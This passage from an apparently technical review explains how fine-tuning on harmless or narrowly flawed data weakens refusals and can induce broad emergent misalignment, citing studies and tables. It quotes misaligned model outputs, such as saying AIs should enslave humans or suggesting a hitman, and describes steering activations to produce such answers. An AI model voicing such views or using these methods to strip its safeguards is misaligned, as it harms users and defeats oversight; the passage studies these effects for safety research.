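| Medical questions | 0.77 | Truthfulness score down 0.069, accuracy on a test of social bias down 2.6 points |
| Programming tasks | 0.31 | Stereotype score up 0.5, with a spread of 0.5 between runs |
| General instructions | 0.26 | General knowledge down 0.8 points, with a spread of 1.4 |
| Empathetic conversations | 0.08 | School mathematics up 6.4 points, general knowledge up 3.0 |

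The setting with the highest score shows the clearest loss, and the one with the lowest score shows a gain. In the two settings with intermediate scores, the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. Four settings with different tests cannot establish how well the score predicts harm, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

Jung and colleagues also used the estimate to choose training examples that would do less damage. In the medical setting, this roughly halved the loss of truthfulness, from 0.069 to 0.038, but the gain in medical accuracy fell from 3.3 points to 1.5. When most useful examples also affect the reference answers, it is hard to improve performance on the new task without harming those answers. When they varied how much damage they would tolerate, the rank correlation between the predicted damage and the divergence measured after training was 0.97 in the medical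 setting and 0.67 in the empathetic conversation setting.

The method protects only what the reference prompts cover. A hospital that chose prompts about general knowledge might not notice if the model became worse at Spanish or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Which failures the base and the data reveal

A linear probe is a quick test for missing features. If the hospital labels a few hundred notes and a probe on the base's representation cannot detect the drug combinations, that information may be missing, or it may be in another of the base's outputs, as it was for CLIP's encodings of left and right. A good result is more useful, because it shows that the information is there and that any later failure must come from how the adapted model uses it. Comparing the probe with a model trained directly on the task would be more informative, but few people adapting a model have enough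 data for that.

Gaps in the adaptation data can also be found in advance. Someone could check a sample of ward notes, even unlabeled ones, for brand names that are common there but missing from the training examples. Such gaps are easy to find when someone knows what to look for. The aerial photographs were harder, because matching their brightness did not help and nobody could have listed the differences between Phoenix and Chicago that mattered.

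The pretraining objective gives a rough idea of which tasks will suit a base model, but the distance that Huang and colleagues propose can be measured only after fine-tuning. Fragility from long pretraining is easier to check. Anyone with the weights can add noise to them and measure how quickly perplexity rises, although the result means little without another version of the model for comparison. For forgetting, a developer can compute the entanglement score before fine-tuning, then monitor the KL divergence during it and stop early.

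These checks can't be used to predict how large the loss will be, because it also depends on the training procedure. With the same base and the same data, Liu and colleagues could make full fine-tuning look better or worse than LoRA by changing the learning rate. To predict a fine-tuned model's score or how much it will forget, one has to choose the learning rate and the method first, and will probably need a short trial run with them.

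## Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour

The hospital's base model refuses to help a user who wants to hurt someone. It learned to refuse in post-training, from examples of refusals and from ratings that favoured them. The hospital then fine-tunes it on patient notes and summaries, which contain nothing harmful and no refusals. After such training, models often answer some harmful requests that they used to refuse. This is called safety drift, a change in measured safety behaviour caused by adaptation with some other aim. It resembles ordinary forgetting, but refusals can disappear while most other abilities remain.

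### From an early warning to a common finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through the data, both models gave more harmful responses on average. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety consistently fell more for some requests, such as those about fraud and malware, than for others. Poorly chosen training settings could also make a model less safe.

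Later studies have covered many more models. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones and others they adapted themselves. The changes in safety were large, and many models improved on some tests but got worse on others.

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a set of tools for measuring and repairing the damage. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA for one pass through harmless data and measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

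| Model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | no data | no data |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | no data | no data |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, by more than 15 points in eleven and by less than 6 in the other four. Training on code nearly eliminated refusals in one Llama model but barely changed them in Qwen3-4B, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how far refusals will fall. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences are unreliable.

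Fine-tuning has also had uneven effects on the safety of medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from, and reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on all six aspects of clinical safety tested, including fairness between demographic groups and the handling of contradictions.

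General safety tests can miss damage in the area where a model will be used. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to draw it into unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The base model was already doing very badly on these prompts, though Seth and colleagues call the change a collapse. The percentages are all consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, in which case the number of refusals fell from two to zero.

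*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended heavily on the languages of the training data and the test, and in some settings the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. These changes were largely unrelated to changes in general ability. Training in languages other than English often altered the models' internal representations less than training in English, but it could still make a model far too compliant or far too ready to refuse.

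### Why most changes to the weights should be harmless

Safety seems to depend on a small part of a model. In one earlier experiment, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. If only a few directions of change matter, most changes should miss them. In a model with n weights, an average of d/n of a random change's squared length lies within any d chosen directions. With ten sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in 100 million.

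An experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) supports this reasoning. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples. In the run they examined most closely, the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes to the base model's weights, each as large as the fine-tuning change in every part of the network, altered that share by only +0.3 and −0.3 points. The direction of the fine-tuning change must therefore make it more damaging than a random change of the same size.

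### How curvature could bend training towards sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training can start in a harmless direction and then curve towards a harmful one. (This is Max Springer's team, not the one that studied long pretraining.)

Let θ* be the base model's weights and Δ a small change to them. The team measures safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as well-judged refusals. If Δu is the amount by which this falls, then approximately

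Δu = ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

Jung and colleagues used this formula to estimate harm to general abilities, but here the Fisher information F is computed for the answers to safety prompts. Those answers are most sensitive to weight changes in the directions where F is large.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the sensitive directions. The theory applies when the model and the task meet three requirements, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

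- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Almost all of F is concentrated in a few directions, and in each of these it is at least λ.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first training step almost misses those directions, so |Pg| is at most a small number ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. In symbols, |P(∇g)g| is at least γ, where ∇g is the matrix that records how the gradient changes from place to place.

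A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. Suppose that a controls how closely a summary follows the doctors' style, b controls how readily the model does whatever it is asked, and safety depends only on b. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − c·a·b, where c is positive and both weights start at zero. At first, changing b doesn't affect the loss, so training moves only a. Once a has grown, raising b also lowers the loss, so training raises b and weakens safety, even though nothing in the data concerns safety. With very small steps, a grows roughly as t and b as ct²/2, where t is training time.

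The general derivation follows the same path. Training with very small steps moves the weights at velocity −g. As the weights move, the velocity changes too, and its initial acceleration is (∇g)g. The position after a short time t is therefore

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g + O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ when t is small. Within the sensitive directions, the velocity term has a length of at most εt and the acceleration term a length of at least γt²/2. The distance moved in those directions is then at least

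γt²/2 − εt − O(t³)

A distance δ in the sensitive directions reduces safety by at least ½λδ², again apart from smaller terms. If ε is negligible, putting γt²/2 in place of δ gives

Δu ≥ ½ · λ · (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

The distance grows with the square of time and the damage with the square of the distance, so the bound grows with the fourth power of time. Doubling t multiplies it by 2⁴ = 16. If the guaranteed loss is 0.01 after 50 training steps, it is 0.16 after 100. (In the team's formal definition, γ already includes the weighting by F, so λ would not appear a second time. The power of t is the same.)

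The bound is useful only for a limited period. Until t reaches about 2ε/γ, the small initial velocity can cancel the drift, so the bound is uninformative. Later, the neglected O(t³) terms can become large. If training moves the parameters directly along the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows as t², which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The theory therefore explains a steep loss of safety after little initial change better than it explains damage in the first few steps.

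### The assumptions and the tests

The simplest version of the proof assumes that the base model is already optimal for every safety skill, meaning that it gives each possible answer exactly the ideal probability. No real model does this, and the models in Seth and colleagues' table refused only 66% to 80% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues say the assumption is stronger than necessary and extend their main results to weaker conditions. The proof also requires a smooth loss and treats training as continuous movement, whereas real training takes large, noisy steps.

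They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that follows only if the curvature coupling exists for the given model and task. Their result is also about the probability of particular answers, which can change without making a model less safe. For example, a model that starts to write "I can't help with that" instead of "I'm sorry, but no" has drifted from its ideal answers but still refuses.

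The team tested two parts of the theory, one of which was low-rank sensitivity. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. This fits the theory, but some of the concentration comes from the method, because an estimate from 100 answers can be nonzero in at most 100 directions.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the resulting change in weights lies in the sensitive directions. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings after training on ordinary harmless data:

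| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama show no increase. The mathematics problems did the most damage to Qwen and the least to Llama, so no single ranking of the datasets by danger is right for both models.

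With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated these ordinary datasets from ones containing harmful answers or bad advice, though it failed for one set of outwardly harmless instructions chosen to be risky. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The team suggests that LoRA's strong new directions make the base model's F a poor guide, or that the score leaves out too much of the curvature. The score is calculated from the change in weights after training, so using it beforehand requires an estimate of that change.

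Most importantly, the study did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computation. The tests support the idea that some directions matter more than others for safety, but they do not establish whether curvature causes training to move in those directions, and they do not test the fourth-power law.

### Shallow safety training

A rival explanation is that safety training changes little beyond the opening of an answer. The model still detects harmful requests, and safety training has taught it to begin its responses to them with an apology. The answers in everyday instruction data begin by helping, so a little fine-tuning on them can reverse that habit.

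Guo, Chen and colleagues give the most detailed evidence for this view in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of two models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. A version of the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals complied with none of the harmful requests before the harmless fine-tuning and with 59.6% afterwards.

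The damage was as quick to repair as to cause. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Making the model begin each answer with a fixed apology, with no further training, cut the 59.6% rate to 2.1%. The apology contains no information about harm, so the model must still have had whatever it needs to refuse. This is good evidence that the damage was shallow in these models.

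Guo and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that the fault lies in the last layers, which determine whether recognising harm leads to a refusal. They replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activity with that of the safe model and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so the replacement would work wherever in the network the change had begun. They also found that F grew elevenfold in part of the last layer. They estimated F from the gradients of refusals, which are naturally small when a model is very likely to refuse and large when it no longer does. Some of the growth may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

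The training method also made a large difference. With LoRA, compliance after 100 examples was only 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly below each model's starting rate. After 5,000 examples, it was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Full fine-tuning also lowered general-knowledge scores. Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is the clearer case of a loss specific to safety, since its general-knowledge score fell by less than 5 points after 100 examples.

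### Similar data and conflicting gradients

Other researchers look for the cause in the training examples. In one account, fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the data used for safety training, because the new task and the safety behaviour then depend on the same weights. This is plausible but hard to test, since most companies do not publish their safety data. It could explain why the same code examples badly damaged one model's safety behaviour but not another's, if the two companies' safety data differed enough. Springer and colleagues object that tasks which look alike can have very different effects on safety, and that simple measures of similarity predict those effects poorly.

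A more specific proposed explanation is that gradients from different examples conflict. A few unusual examples that look harmless would push the weights in directions that undo safety training, and the rest would have little effect. Earlier work did find that some harmless examples are much more damaging than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that the most damaging examples often contained lists or mathematics.

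If conflict were the main cause, fine-tuning on examples with little conflict should keep a model safe. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to find the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and compared them with 100 random ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests after full fine-tuning on each set.

| Safety training before fine-tuning | Before | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
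|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 further examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 further examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less harm than random ones in five of the six comparisons, so conflict has some effect, but they did more harm in the sixth. Compliance was still above 52% in every case, so removing the examples with the most conflict would not have protected any of these models. It is unknown whether the same holds for LoRA, where 100 examples did much less damage.

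### Cumulative drift

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They trained one copy of each model on unsafe answers and another on preferences for safe ones. The difference in weights between each copy and the original gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned the original with LoRA on harmless instructions and measured how far its weights moved along each direction.

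In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Qwen3-8B's weights moved quickly at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. This fits an earlier idea that a safe model's weights lie in a basin, a region where small changes do little harm until they push the weights outside it. Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on one of the two datasets, so the collapse is not always sudden.

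These paths only partly support the geometric theory. Damage grew faster than distance, as a quadratic loss implies. But the theory predicts that drift accelerates early on, while Qwen's drift was fastest at the beginning. The comparison is imperfect because the danger direction is not the same as the set of sensitive directions in F, and because the team used LoRA, for which the overlap score also failed.

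Wang and colleagues also scored training examples by how strongly one training step on each would push the weights towards danger rather than safety. They then fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 examples grouped by score. In 10 of 12 settings, each lower-scoring group did less damage than the one above it. Qwen3-8B complied with 71.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring group from Dolly, and 2.6% after the lowest. The overall direction in which the weights move therefore seems to matter a good deal, but this doesn't explain why harmless data should push them towards danger.

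These accounts are mostly compatible. Cumulative drift describes how the weights move, shallow training explains why a small movement can have a large effect, and curvature is one possible reason for the direction of movement. I think shallow training has the strongest case at present, because the other accounts do not predict quick repair as directly. The claim that a few conflicting examples are the main cause has the weakest support.

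### Incoherent answers and disagreeing tests

Most of these studies use an automatic judge to assess the models' answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning can produce answers that such judges assess poorly. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions from four published collections. The main judge was Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

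After training on one dataset of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered the safety questions with a single letter. The share of answers that Llama Guard called unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although a lone letter C wouldn't help anyone do harm. A test that counts refusals would also record such an answer as a loss of safety, because it isn't a refusal. Counting these answers as safe would be misleading too, because they don't show whether the model would refuse or comply if it could still write a sentence. The team recommends measuring how fluent the answers are alongside every safety score.

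The conclusion also depends on the number of passes through the data. In most of these models, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. People who adapt models usually choose the most accurate version, which tended to be a late one. For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard flagged 5.1% of answers as harmful before fine-tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Seth and colleagues found that refusals fell by as much as 39.9 points in the same model after one pass. They used different data for most tasks and counted refusals rather than harmful answers, but they may also have tested the model near its worst because they stopped after one pass.

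A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous instead of declining to discuss it. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, only some of the answers models gave were harmful. For the smallest Llama model, trained on general instructions, how often it answered and how often it gave harmful answers often moved in opposite directions during training.

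Even with one judge, the choice of questions can reverse the result. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics looked clearly safer than its base on one collection of harmful questions and less safe on another. In the SafeTune results, Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical data refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another. Fraser and colleagues had found that small changes to the setup, such as how randomly a model chooses its words, could noticeably change its safety score. A difference of a few points between two fine-tuning methods is therefore weak evidence that one is safer, unless it appears across several tests and repeated runs.

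### When the judge reacts to fine-tuning itself

A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning if the judge makes few mistakes and its error rates stay the same. But fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, which can change the error rates.

Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

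m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the true rate of harmful answers, p, from 5% to 11%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers both before and after. If the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, f, also rises from 2% to 7%, the measured rate goes from 6.4% to 16.1%, a rise of almost 10 points when the true rise is 6.

Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs of this. Over three training runs, their classifier flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards. But after fine-tuning it also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests. In one check, an author read answers without knowing which model had written them. Among those the author marked as safe, the classifier had flagged 3 of 148 from the base model and 9 of 135 from the fine-tuned one.

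Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs, also without knowing which model had written them. By their judgements, harmful answers had risen by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% of the 14.1-point rise measured by the classifier. The author's own readings also found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, though too few to rule out chance. On a second family of models, two of four readers detected an increase and two did not, so even careful human reading does not always establish whether harmful answers have increased.

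### What survives the corrections

The three outside readers confirmed that the effect exists in answers from a model trained only on harmless data. Guo and colleagues report much larger increases, of 50 points or more, which far exceed the errors that the Korean readings revealed. Some of their evidence also does not depend on a judge. When they examined the probabilities of the first word, the fine-tuned model still showed signs of a refusal in its inner layers, but words that begin a compliant answer had become more likely by the final layer.

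In at least some cases, drift also involves more than general damage to the model. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its summaries moved closer to the reference summaries, gaining 8.2 points on a standard measure of shared wording, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the classifier flagged still rose by 4.5 points. General damage may have contributed, because the model's score for general tasks fell. Nobody checked the 4.5-point rise against human readings, and if the classifier overstated it as much as before, the true increase would be between about 2 and 3.5 points.

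The evidence does not support a typical rate of drift or a reliable ranking of subjects by risk. Fine-tuning on mathematics barely weakened safety in Seth and colleagues' experiments but weakened it greatly in Springer and colleagues' Qwen model. Some medical models became safer than their base models. Several of the largest declines in safety came from full fine-tuning with settings that also damaged general knowledge, so a hospital that used LoRA on a few hundred examples might see very little change.

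A team might also miss the change by testing in the wrong language. The classifier flagged no more of Tiny Aya's English answers than before fine-tuning, so a team that tested only in English would have concluded that the model was no more harmful. The flagged share of Korean answers rose to about 18% even when the training data contained no Korean.

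## Why narrow training sometimes changes behaviour broadly and sometimes barely spreads

The hospital's notes contained nothing harmful, and the main risk was that its model would refuse less often. Suppose the hospital had instead trained the model on summaries that each recommended a wrong dose. The model would probably get doses wrong. In some experiments, models trained on narrow faults like this also gave malicious answers about marriage, money and politics. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples is called emergent misalignment. Training can also spread too little, as when developers train a model to behave well in one kind of situation and it continues to behave badly in others.

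### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and his colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. Their follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

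The team then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

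These rates depend on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the team had selected the eight questions, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

As a control, the team trained another model on the same insecure code, but had the user in each example ask for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code matters, as well as the code itself. Another control distinguishes the broad misalignment from the safety drift described in the previous section. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming malicious in ordinary conversation, whereas the original insecure-code models mostly refused harmful requests but could be malicious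 in ordinary conversation.

### Large effects in some models and small ones in others

Results for other models and training data vary widely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarises a 2025 study by Dickson that fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found very little misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found considerable misalignment in four open models trained on subtly harmful advice. The studies used different judges, so only large differences in the table mean much.

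| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% | 0% before fine-tuning | Betley and colleagues |
| Nine open models | Insecure code | 0.68% | 0.07% before fine-tuning | Dickson, in Kaplan |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% | 4.5% to 8.0% after the same code presented as educational | Nadaf |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful medical advice | 20.7% | 0% after correct advice | Vetter and colleagues |
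| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 0% after correct advice | Vetter and colleagues |

The Qwen2.5-14B result fits poorly with the claim about intent, since the educational version did at least as much damage as the plain one. Nadaf could detect an effect of intent only in the first training step, which pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code was not framed as educational. The difference was about 7% of the push that both versions gave.

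The format of the training data accounts for part of the apparent effect of its topic. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower after training on the programming version than after training on the advice version. The test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble the advice version more closely.

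The format of the test matters for the same reason. Dickson found that the rate of misalignment doubled when the models had to answer in a structured data format. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers written as Python code, misalignment rose in all their insecure-code models, even some that had shown none before. A low rate in ordinary chat can therefore mean that the test was too unlike the training data to trigger the misalignment.

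Reasoning can also hide the change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still hid some of the effect, so the content of the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment used small models and questions that were recognisable as tests, but a hospital that turns reasoning off to save money should also test the model with reasoning off.

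### The persona account

The most popular explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or persona, during pretraining, because it has to predict text by many kinds of writer. Post-training then makes a helpful assistant the model's usual persona. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model towards a character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user. The model also takes on that character's other views, so its answers about marriage and politics change too.

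An idealised version treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Let M be a malicious persona and H the helpful one. After the examples x₁ to xₙ, the odds between them are

P(M | data) / P(H | data) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(x₁ | M) / P(x₁ | H)] × … × [P(xₙ | M) / P(xₙ | H)]

Suppose the odds of M over H start at one to a million, and each piece of insecure code is twice as likely to come from M as from H. Twenty examples multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two personas equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, H is as likely to write it as M, so each ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, but the formula shows why, under this account, the same code could have such different effects depending on intent.

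Vetter and colleagues tested the account by breaking each model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They compared the features of models trained on harmful advice with those of models trained on correct advice. Harmful training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make a model drop its restrictions, and weakened features linked to refusal and empathy. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment, so the team picked about 30 candidates per model by hand.

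They then strengthened single features in models that had never seen harmful training data. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is normally active when a user tries to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Only a fifth of the candidate features had any such effect, but randomly chosen features had almost none. Weakening one feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

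The team also searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. This suggests that villainous text alone is not enough. The persona account can explain the difference if the villain has to speak in the assistant's role, since a model can learn to continue a story about a tyrant without changing how it answers users. But the model-written phrasing could also be responsible, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

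### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf asked whether the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the harmful fine-tuning begins. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with many pairs of descriptions and kept the four directions that accounted for most of the difference. These directions span a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional space in which the model represents each token.

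Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including medicine and code. The average overlap between the four subspaces was 0.51, where 1 means identical. That is 657 times the overlap expected by chance, but the ratio is this large partly because random subspaces of this size hardly overlap at all. About 82% of the part they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

The main experiment removed the shared subspace during training. If h is the model's internal activity at some point and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the activity becomes

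h − UUᵀh

at every step of fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. With the subspace removed throughout, none were. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the amount added, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and nearly all the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced no misaligned answers.

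A third experiment removed the subspace from the gradients without altering the activity, so the weights that write to these directions could not change along them. The rate barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A plausible reason is that the original weights can already produce activity along these directions, so training only has to change what triggers it. The comparison with the runs that altered the activity is not exact, because the gradient runs trained fewer weights.

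The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn its training task. Its tendency to give harmful advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a bad adviser, and so unable to learn either narrow or broad misbehaviour. It could still learn from harmless data. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by about 36%, so either much of the behaviour no longer depended on the subspace, or removing it was less effective at that stage.

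All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, but he cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same operation during training reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. When they pushed a model away from the persona direction instead of removing the direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, so there is good reason to be careful about using such interventions as a safeguard.

These results complicate the distinction between inherited and induced defects. Emergent misalignment is an induced defect, since the original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers. But the experiment with the added subspace shows that the original model could already produce such answers when its activity was shifted in the right direction. Fine-tuning turned this existing ability into normal behaviour. Ordinary tests of the base would not have revealed the ability, because they measure what the model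 usually does. Nadaf's base had already been through post-training, so the results do not show whether pretraining or post-training created the subspace.

Betley and colleagues found some evidence that pretraining, without post-training, is enough for narrow training to cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and it too gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. However, it answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a small web application. This made it hard to tell misaligned answers from more insecure code.

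### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues argue that talk of personas makes an ordinary kind of generalisation seem mysterious. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the base model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, they calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the network layer with the strongest correlation, so the relation for single prompts must be much weaker.

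Their better argument against a single evil persona is that different datasets change the model in different ways. For models trained on medical and on financial advice, the directions that separated misaligned from aligned activity had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Nadaf reported that three misaligned models shared nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from harmful advice, so the two results are compatible.

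Li and colleagues also instructed an ordinary model to be evil, and its harmfulness did not fall with distance from any training data. A fine-tuned model therefore behaves differently from one playing a villain everywhere. This rules out a complete switch of persona, but a partial shift that depends on context could still explain their results.

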